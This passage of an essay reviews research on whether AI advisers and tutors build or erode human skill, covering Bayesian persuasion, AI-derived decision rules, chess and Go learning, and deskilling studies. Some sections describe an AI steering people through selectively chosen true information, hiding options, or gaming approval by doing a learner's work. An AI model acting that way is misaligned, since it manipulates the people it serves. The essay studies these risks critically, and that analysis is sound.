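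He might not keep that skill if he never uses it. In the model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people gain skill through practice and lose it when they delegate, and they delegate more when AI improves their immediate results. AI help can therefore raise their performance at first but eventually leave it lower than it would have been without help. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a whole economy, in which general knowledge can eventually vanish if AI recommendations are accurate enough and people readily cut back their own effort to learn. In that model, people's welfare is generally highest when the AI's accuracy is below the maximum. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that the move from 80 to 100 per cent may erode the 80 per cent he could fall back on.

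### Steering people who reason perfectly

An adviser can steer someone without lying to him. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate. The judge knows which method he chose, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

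The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and it clears the other 40. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she knows that the chance of guilt is even. The model assumes that ties go to the prosecutor, so she convicts. In total, she convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty, and she makes no error of reasoning.

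The same arithmetic applies to lunch. Suppose the adviser wants the boosted man to eat big meals, which suit him on 20 days out of 100. It sets up a test that recommends a big meal on all of those days and on 20 of the other 80. When the test recommends a big meal, there is an even chance that it suits him, so he may as well follow the recommendation. He is right on 20 of the 40 days when he eats a big meal and on all 60 of the other days. His score is 80 per cent, the same as he would have scored with no adviser.

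So he has no bad results to complain about, and everything the adviser has told him is true. But it could have brought him to 100 per cent, and it used its knowledge to sell him 40 big lunches instead. Hertwig and Ryall's boost protects him from nudges that rely on his bias, but not from someone who decides what he gets to find out.

A rule that an AI may boost but never nudge could even encourage it to steer people through information. Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, models a principal who can influence an agent's decision through information or by changing how the agent responds to it. He suggests that limits on nudges and defaults may push the principal toward the first method. This needn't be bad for people, since they may learn more. The two methods can also reinforce each other, so limiting one might make the other less useful.

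Giving someone selective information isn't always a sign of conflicting goals, either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI that fully shares a person's goals may still hide things from her. In one example, a user picks a version of a program from a list, and only the AI knows which versions will work on her machine. If it has no other way to tell her, its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work. The AI no longer has this reason to hide anything if it can freely explain what it knows and she can understand the explanation.

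A loyal AI may also hide information because people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives her the exact values, and a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose wrongly more often when they think less is at stake. If she reads in the manual that the better setting is worth only 1, she chooses wrongly fairly often. The summary leaves her expecting it to be worth 4, so she takes more care than if she knew it was worth 1. Under their assumptions, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so a loyal AI gives her the summary.

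The AI could instead boost her so that she made fewer mistakes with the manual. That would shrink the advantage of the summary, but Emmons and colleagues prove that for any level of error, however low, the AI does best in some situations by withholding information. An outsider who saw an AI give people conclusions without details couldn't tell from that alone whether it was protecting them from confusion or preserving its influence.

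Correct reasoning is also not always an advantage against someone with other goals. Bervoets, Faure and Renou point to earlier models in which people who update their beliefs with a bias get more information out of a strategic sender than perfect reasoners do. For example, if the diner stubbornly insisted on better than even odds before eating a big meal, the adviser would have to give him a more reliable test.

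The boosted diner is exposed to all this because his skill covers only the odds, and he needs someone else to tell him what x is today. He would depend on the adviser much less if it could teach him to judge x for himself, perhaps from how far he had walked and how hungry he felt. That would be a far more ambitious boost than the one in Hertwig and Ryall's model, and it would work only if the adviser could put what it knows into a form he could learn.

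## Can people learn from a machine that knows far more than they do?

Teaching the diner to judge his own needs would work only if a person could learn what the adviser knows. Nobody has a superintelligence to test this with, but machines already beat every human at chess and Go, and simpler programs can work out the best way to plan in small artificial tasks. Researchers have taught people to use some of these machines' strategies.

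### From a machine's strategy to a rule in words

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, developed a method that writes rules for people automatically. In one of their tasks, people chose between three mortgages. Each had one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the last 25. All nine rates were hidden, and people could uncover only three before choosing. The method has five steps:

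1. Describe the problem mathematically, as a series of decisions about what to look at next and when to stop looking.
2. Have a program find the best strategy for that problem.
3. Have a second program study examples of the strategy and describe it as a logical formula, using ready-made terms such as "not yet looked at" and "furthest away".
4. Turn the formula into instructions in a fixed order, and prune conditions that add nothing.
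5. Replace the terms with everyday words, using a dictionary that the researchers wrote for the task.

The best strategy in step 2 is the one that gives the best results after subtracting the cost of thinking. The score of a strategy h in an environment e is

RR(h, e) = E[R | h, e] − λ × E[N | h, e]

where R is the reward from the final choice, N is the number of things the person looks at and λ is the cost of each look.

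The mortgage rule came from a simpler game with hidden rewards, in which a player takes three steps and the rewards vary more at each step. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which each look at a reward takes 1 off the player's score. Suppose a player looks at only one reward. If it is good, she goes there, and otherwise she takes another route without looking, which is worth 0 on average. Looking at a first-step reward, which is −4, −2, +2 or +4, gains her 1.5 on average, or 0.5 after subtracting 1 for the look. Looking at a final reward, which is −48, −24, +24 or +48, gains her 18 on average, or 17 after the same subtraction.

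The best strategy therefore starts at the far end. In the mortgage task, the instructions told people to uncover the rates for the last 25 years until they had seen them all or found the lowest possible rate. The same formula, translated with a different dictionary, became an instruction for people planning a road trip to look up the most distant hotels first.

People without the instructions picked the cheapest mortgage 47 per cent of the time, and people with them did so 81 per cent of the time. In a separate test, people's clicks matched the machine's strategy 69 per cent of the time when the instructions were a flowchart and 85 per cent when they were ordered steps.

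The instructions stayed on the screen throughout the experiment, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have followed them without understanding why they made sense. At most, the experiment demonstrated a short-term boost, like printing a finished frequency tree beside a test result.

### Taking the tutor away

Callaway and colleagues did test people without help. Their automated tutor gave players feedback on how they made decisions. When a player looked in the wrong place, it highlighted where she should have looked and made her wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. Everyone then played without feedback. The scores below run from 0 for choosing at random to 100 for the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

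| Test, with no tutor present | Trained by the tutor | Practised alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94 | 77 |
| Harder game, a day later | 81 | 58 |
| Game with a complicated best strategy (separate training) | 77 | 59 |
| Planning a road trip | 52 | 44 |

In the first two games, telling players which move they should have made worked no better than practice. In another experiment, neither the delays nor the highlighting helped on its own.

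The most worrying result came from the road trip. The same strategy would have worked well there, but many people didn't apply it, and the tutor's pupils did only slightly better than people who got feedback on their moves. Another group kept using the strategy in a game where it wasn't especially effective. Callaway and colleagues conclude that people had learned a particular strategy rather than why it works. They don't want such tutors used in the real world until the tutors teach people when a strategy applies.

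Later tutors have taught harder strategies. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the approach to tasks in which people never get complete information. Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, modelled a choice between investments that a real financial institution had faced. The learner decides which experts to consult about which projects, and the experts differ in reliability and price. About 100 people trained with the tutor, and their decision strategies improved significantly compared with two control groups, although the problems they solved were still simulated.

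Language models may also make the last step of the method easier. Somebody had to write Becker and colleagues' dictionary by hand, but in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models turn experienced tutors' unspoken knowledge into written guidelines that novices use to respond to students' mistakes.

### Passing the skill on

People make a machine's discovery more fully their own if they can teach it to each other. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 people and a game of ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each. A program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered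 it.

Another 15 groups started with five people and three machines. Four all-human generations followed, and each player chose someone from the previous generation to copy, knowing the candidates' average scores but not which were machines. In nine groups, people in every later generation learned the strategy, including those who had only copied other people, but in the other six it died out. Around 30 to 50 per cent of players in each later generation described the strategy when asked how they had played, so at least some understood what they were copying.

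Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can have a lasting effect on human culture if people would struggle to find it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works better. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, but it hasn't met the second condition so far, because biologists haven't gained new intuitions of their own from its predictions.

The players could see that the strategy worked because the game kept score, and 87 per cent of them copied the highest scorer available. People learning from a superintelligence how to choose a career would have no score to check. They might wait decades for the result, and they would never find out how a different career would have gone. They might therefore reject a good method, or accept a bad one because they trusted the superintelligence.

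### What Go players learned

Professional Go players learned from machines without anyone designing a course for them. AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs appeared over the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one such program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

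Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from the program's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before by move 21. Players also got better at responding to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

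They became more original too. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

This compares play before and after, so other changes in professional Go around 2016 could have contributed. The programs are still the most likely cause, because the rise was sudden and followed decades of little change. The skill also seems to be the players' own, because they must play tournament games without a program's help.

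### Teaching grandmasters an idea without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that a chess program had learned and people lacked. The program, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction, v, in the space of these lists.

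When AlphaZero considers a move, it compares its preferred line of play with worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the numbers for the position t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the numbers for the same point in a worse line. Schut and colleagues searched for the simplest v, roughly the one with the fewest non-zero entries, for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. The condition therefore requires the concept to be present at least as strongly in the good plan as in the bad one throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

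Many of these directions were useless or already familiar to people. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it did better on new examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. To remove the familiar ones, they then kept only those that patterns from AlphaZero's games consistently accounted for better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

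Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took the lessons. Each solved puzzles based on three or four undisclosed concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

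In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, that small weakness made it worth giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster called a similar plan from the same concept "not natural".

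The study was small and had no control group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from players learning to look for strange moves in general. They also chose concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. They set aside the part of its strength that comes from computing power, which people can't learn.

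The grandmasters may have acquired a skill that nobody can fully put into words. They can test it by playing, but they can't inspect each part of it as a nurse can inspect each of the four questions about depression.

Franklin (2022) suggests in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that global and counterfactual explanations are closer to boosts, while local explanations and those based on concepts are closer to nudges. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, a global explanation describes how the software treats applicants in general, a counterfactual one identifies what change would have got her the loan, and a local one identifies which of her details counted most. AlphaZero's concepts complicate this proposal, because they seem to have helped the grandmasters with positions they had never seen, as a boost should. Testing what someone can do after an explanation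 is probably more useful than classifying the explanation.

### What a short rule leaves out

Becker and colleagues call their rules "lossy simplifications" and accept that some strategies may be too complex to describe in words. Callaway and colleagues' results suggest a similar limit. In the game with a complicated best strategy, only 17 per cent of the tutor's pupils learned to plan in a way that resembled it.

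Human concepts may also describe the strongest parts of a machine's thinking least well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers represent human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive its better play.

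The mortgage rule is a simplification, and it can lead a borrower to the more expensive loan. In Becker and colleagues' task, one mortgage averages 0.5 per cent in the first year, 1.5 per cent for the next five and 2.5 per cent for the last 25. Another starts at 2.5 per cent and falls to 0.5 per cent in the same stages. Suppose someone borrows £100,000 and pays only the interest until the end. Over 31 years she pays £70,500 on the rising mortgage and £22,500 on the falling one, so she does well to follow the rule and look at the long-term rates. But if she repays the loan after six years, she pays £8,000 on the rising mortgage and £10,000 on the falling one, so following the rule costs her an extra £2,000.

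In a hypothetical group of 100 borrowers, 30 will repay after six years, but only 20 of those 30 know they will. A longer rule could be that people compare the early rates if they expect to repay within seven years.

| How borrowers choose | Number who get the cheaper loan | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 70 | £600 |
| Longer rule, with nobody wrongly expecting to repay early | 90 | £200 |
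| Longer rule, with one person wrongly expecting to repay early | 89 | £680 |
| An adviser that can predict who will repay early | 100 | £0 |

A single mistake is enough to make the longer rule worse on average. Someone who takes the rising mortgage and then keeps it for 31 years pays an extra £48,000, which is more than the combined £40,000 that the rule saves the 20 people who repay early. She could reduce the loss by switching loans. Still, a more accurate rule can do more harm than a cruder one if people sometimes misapply it. To teach well, a machine would have to allow for its pupils' mistakes as well as the facts about mortgages.

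Neither rule helps the ten people who will repay early without expecting to. The adviser might predict this from thousands of details about their lives, too many to fit in a rule short enough to remember. The adviser could tell each of them which loan to take, but they would have to ask again next time.

### Proofs that people can trust but not follow

Mathematicians now face this problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), AI systems are producing proofs and, in a few cases, have solved problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

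If an AI writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, mathematicians can rely on the proof even if it is far too long for anyone to read. Somebody may later find a shorter proof, but one may not exist. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s that, in any formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some short statements have only extremely long proofs.

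People may learn little from a machine's result, even a short one. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which roughly says that if a polynomial map passes a certain test, another polynomial map can undo it. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Terence Tao set out to understand the counterexample well enough that it would seem less miraculous. Mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculation without learning how anyone could have thought of it, or where else the same idea might work.

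Tao also spoke that month at the International Congress of Mathematicians about why mathematicians need to start asking about their field's goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). The mathematician William Thurston gave one answer in 1994, when he wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. On that view, producing a correct proof that nobody understands is only part of the job.

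Such a proof is still valuable to mathematicians, because they can build on the theorem without understanding why it is true. But giving them the proof is closer to the adviser telling the diner what to eat than to teaching him to judge for himself. The mathematicians would gain a skill if they also learned the ideas behind the proof well enough to use them on another problem. A superintelligence might be the best available teacher of those ideas, but it would have to do more than produce the proof.

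Mathematicians have a protection that most pupils lack. The proof-checking program Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so they needn't trust the AI that found it. No program can certify advice about whether to marry or change careers. Someone who can't follow the reasoning behind the advice has to judge it mostly by the adviser's reputation, or by asking someone else who may not understand it either.

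## Do today's AI assistants build human skill or erode it?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves wanted to learn from them, but most people who open an AI assistant want a problem solved, and any skill they gain is incidental. Researchers can adapt the reversibility test to find out whether they gain any. They would give people an assistant, take it away, and compare how well those people work alone with how well people who never had it do. If the people who had the assistant do better, it worked as a boost. They may also do worse, which the original test didn't allow for.

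### Practising with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions.

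Students' practice grades rose by 48 per cent with GPT Base, a plain chatbot, and by 127 per cent with GPT Tutor. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had an assistant, while the GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues think students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

GPT Tutor was clearly the safer design, but it wasn't much of a boost. Its users did more than twice as well as the textbook group during practice, but only about as well in the exam. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in maths teaching, combines all the trial's results into an average effect of 0.03 standard deviations. That average doesn't show the difference between the two chatbots, or between scores with and without them.

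Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent.

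The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging (finding and fixing errors). Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to debug.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

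| What people did | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
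| Had AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so perhaps the better programmers just asked better questions. Everyone also took the quiz straight after the task, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered a month later. Still, all six people in the first and last rows let the AI write their code, and only the two high scorers went on to ask how it worked.

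### Nineteen experienced doctors

People can also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 Polish doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 their clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

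In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the software and 25.3 per cent of those they examined with it. Both later figures are lower than the earlier one, although the drop to 25.3 per cent could be chance. Someone who compared only the two later figures would conclude that AI had improved detection by about three percentage points.

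Other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The later patients were also slightly younger, though the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

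Three months also seems a very short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose their ability to recognize polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the software was off. If so, they had lost attention rather than skill and might recover it quickly, but patients whose adenomas they missed in the meantime could still be harmed.

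### Who does the step that builds the skill?

People probably learn and keep a skill by doing one particular part of the work, which would explain all three results. A student learns algebra by deciding what to do next, a programmer learns to debug by debugging, and a doctor stays good at spotting polyps by looking for them. If an assistant takes over that step, the person loses the practice even when the outcome improves. If it takes over something else, such as searching for a clear explanation, the person may have more time to practise.

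Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found evidence of both effects. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary ChatGPT. This group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, though rule-breaking during the test may explain about a fifth of that gain. On a test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the group was still 3.9 points ahead, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

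Contractor and Reyes then used the chat logs to sort the students who had used AI by what they used it for. The table gives each group's difference from the students without AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | Share of users | Essay with AI allowed | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help them understand | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
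| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| To do the work for them | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The last row covers only about half a dozen students, and the figures for the later essay and test are imprecise. Even so, the students who handed in the best essays seem to have kept no benefit a week later.

Experiments that push students towards one way of using AI or the other are better evidence, because the students don't choose how they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised their later test scores. In another, written guidance got students to paste in questions less often but didn't improve their exam results.

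The time students spend working may matter as much as their method. The undergraduates had the same 35 minutes with or without AI, and most used all of it, but students working at home can finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses among AI users came mainly from those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did equally well on the exams.

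### Assistants that teach

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let university teachers design AI tools for their own courses. Some built tutors that asked questions, and others had students interview simulated clients. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. The trial covered 7,200 students and compared courses that introduced the tools immediately with courses that waited a term.

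The tools raised scores in exams without AI by about 0.3 standard deviations, though the plausible values run from nearly zero to 0.6. That is a better result than GPT Tutor's, and it comes from whole terms of teaching. But the teachers used 33 kinds of tool, and Li and colleagues can't tell which ones worked. Designing a tool may also have led teachers to rethink their courses, which would explain some of the gain.

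AI companies now offer learning modes that try to teach people instead of just giving them answers. Experiments with similarly structured conversations suggest that this can work. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which a set sequence of prompts raised learners' later test scores by 0.78 standard deviations. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports another, with about 110 people studying for a bar exam. Those who worked through structured scenes with AI learned more than those with a plain assistant, and a month later they still scored 18.9 percentage points higher than when they started. The evidence was stronger for applying legal rules to facts than for writing long arguments.

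So some assistants pass the adapted reversibility test, at least for a month or a term. Even a plain chatbot can pass it if people use it to understand things.

### What people think they have learned

Someone who uses an assistant every day has to guess how good her work would be without it, and people's guesses vary a lot in accuracy. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their scores on the later test. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3 percentage points on average, close to the measured 3.9, while those who had not been allowed to use it guessed 25.5.

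The evidence is mixed on whether trying an assistant is enough to correct people's beliefs about its effects on them. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who worked without AI correctly reported learning more than those who used it. But Contractor and Reyes cite a study of experienced software developers who believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Even if students' beliefs are accurate on average, many students could be badly wrong about themselves in opposite directions.

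Other people may find it just as hard to judge. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a website where programmers practise for competitions. One user may let AI replace practice and another may use it to practise better, yet both can submit equally good solutions. Yao's results suggest that supervised contests where AI is unavailable can help distinguish between them. An employer who sees only finished work doesn't have that evidence.

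### Losing a skill and losing one's own values

A person can lose some skills without losing autonomy. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide a person's autonomy in a domain, such as medicine or investing, into two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in that domain. Authentic value-formation is the ability to form values and preferences there that are really one's own.

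A programmer who forgets how to code by hand may have lost nothing important if she writes better programs with AI. A doctor who can no longer tell when the software is wrong is in a worse position, because she is still responsible for the decision. AI systems often fail without any sign, so she depends on her own knowledge to notice when they do. She may also lose confidence in that knowledge and defer to the software when she shouldn't.

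Buijsman and colleagues worry more about damage to values. They describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a writing assistant biased for or against it, and their own opinions shifted towards the assistant's bias. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 per cent when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. Because this effect lasted, it looks like a boost by the reversibility test, even though people had learned only the AI's errors.

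Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can often regain a lost skill, sometimes simply by working without the AI. A change in values is harder to detect, and the person may not want to reverse it. This seems right, but there is little evidence that assistants change people's values over years. Both experiments tested people soon after they used the AI.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in real use by having the AI assistant Claude rate 1.5 million of its conversations from December 2025. Sharma and McCain were then at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to avoid one of these failures, so a driver with GPS who can't navigate by the stars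 is no less empowered.

The most common severe risk, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked the assistant for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

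Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a chat log seldom shows what a person values or what she did next. It also doesn't show whether she could have written the message herself, so the study is better evidence about values and judgement than about skill.

### Why quick answers win

Users gave a thumbs-up to the conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation. That matters because companies train assistants on people's preferences, often through a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. They add that people may sometimes want to defer to an assistant, which isn't always a mistake.

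Teaching is also at a disadvantage because the effort comes first and the benefit later. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had AI write all their code finished two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 points lower on the quiz. An employer would notice the time saved first. In *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), high school students did more thinking when AI tutored them than when it solved the problem for them, but they also showed more signs of stress.

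*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked AI for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not fully explain the difference.

Even a company that wanted to teach could easily fail to notice whether it was succeeding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data show how people use the abilities they have, not whether they are forming new ones. In Li and colleagues' trial, for example, students learned more, but their satisfaction and engagement did not detectably change. A company that tracked only those two measures would have had no reason to keep the tools.

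Some incentives favour learning over quick answers. Contractor and Reyes's students enjoyed the task more with AI, and most who used it did so to understand the topic. Many students in Li and colleagues' trial asked for harder and more varied practice questions. But both groups knew a test was coming. People seem quite willing to learn when they expect to have to work without help, and a reliable assistant gives them less reason to expect that.

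### How much of this would apply to a superintelligence?

More capable AI hasn't obviously changed these results so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used the stronger ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the lessons rarely needed the extra ability. But the gap between those two models is very small compared with the gap between ChatGPT-4 and a superintelligence, so it would be rash to extrapolate far.

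The mechanism should carry over to a superintelligence, because it depends on how people learn. Someone who never looks for errors won't get better at finding them, however capable the assistant is. A superintelligence would probably make it easier to stop looking. With today's assistants, people still have to catch mistakes and think about what instructions to give. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that do the work without needing such input, and a superintelligence might need hardly any.

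A superintelligence could also be a much better teacher. One teacher in Li and colleagues' trial rewrote his tool's instructions several times and still couldn't stop it from giving away answers. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) describes a pilot of a tutoring system in which seven of eight students found the system's questions helpful for deeper thinking, but only three thought it adapted properly when they were unsure. A superintelligence might recognise which step a student needed to do herself and do only the others, so that she could work fast and still learn. But if its developers trained it to win approval, it might learn to do that step too.

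None of these experiments can show what happens to someone who has had such an adviser since childhood. The participants had learned to read, argue and make decisions before they used AI, and most of the studies lasted between an hour and a term. An adult who loses a skill may relearn it faster than someone who never had it could learn it, so the results could make dependence look easier to reverse than it would be for the next generation.

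People wouldn't need to keep every skill. If software found every polyp, a doctor's ability to spot them might matter little. She would still need to judge whether to trust the software, and she would get little practice at that if she saw its answer before forming her own. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast cancer screening trial that avoided this problem. A radiologist and an AI read each scan separately, and a woman went for further tests if either found something suspicious. The clinic caught more cancers than it had with two radiologists, and the radiologist still had to read every scan.

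## Does choosing what to teach people govern what they choose?

Patients' decisions about screening can also depend on what someone taught them first. Suppose a clinic offers everyone at 60 a scan for a slow-growing cancer. For every 1,000 people scanned, 3 fewer die of the cancer over the next ten years, but 100 get a false alarm and 10 are treated for a growth that would never have harmed them. Given these figures, sensible people could either accept or refuse the scan.

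A year before the invitations go out, a superintelligent teacher offers the same people a free course. It has prepared two courses but has time to teach only one. The false-alarm course teaches people to work out how many of those who test positive are ill. The small-risks course teaches them to compare a small chance of dying with dangers they already guard against, such as house fires. Neither course mentions the scan. Everything in both is true, nobody has to attend, and the skills last, so either course would count as a long-term boost. The teacher forecasts that 25 per cent of people will accept the scan after the false-alarm course and 55 per cent after the small-risks course.

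That gap of 30 percentage points is the teacher's steering range, which means how far the forecast outcome varies across the curricula it could offer. A curriculum here is the set of skills on offer, with their order, examples and timing. If C is the set of possible curricula and p(c) is the forecast share of people who accept the scan after curriculum c, then

steering range = highest p(c) − lowest p(c), for all c in C

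Each pupil still makes her own choice, but the teacher has decided whether a quarter of them or more than half will have the scan. It can't teach everything at once, so it has to choose what to teach, and if it knows the result of each curriculum, choosing a curriculum also means choosing a result. The same is true of teaching nothing, if the teacher knows that 45 per cent of untaught people accept. Carolyn has the same problem when she chooses a layout for the cafeteria.

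The averages hide some of the teacher's power. Suppose its forecast for 100 people breaks down like this:

| Number of people | After the false-alarm course | After the small-risks course |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | Accept | Refuse |
| 35 | Refuse | Accept |
| 40 | Refuse | Refuse |

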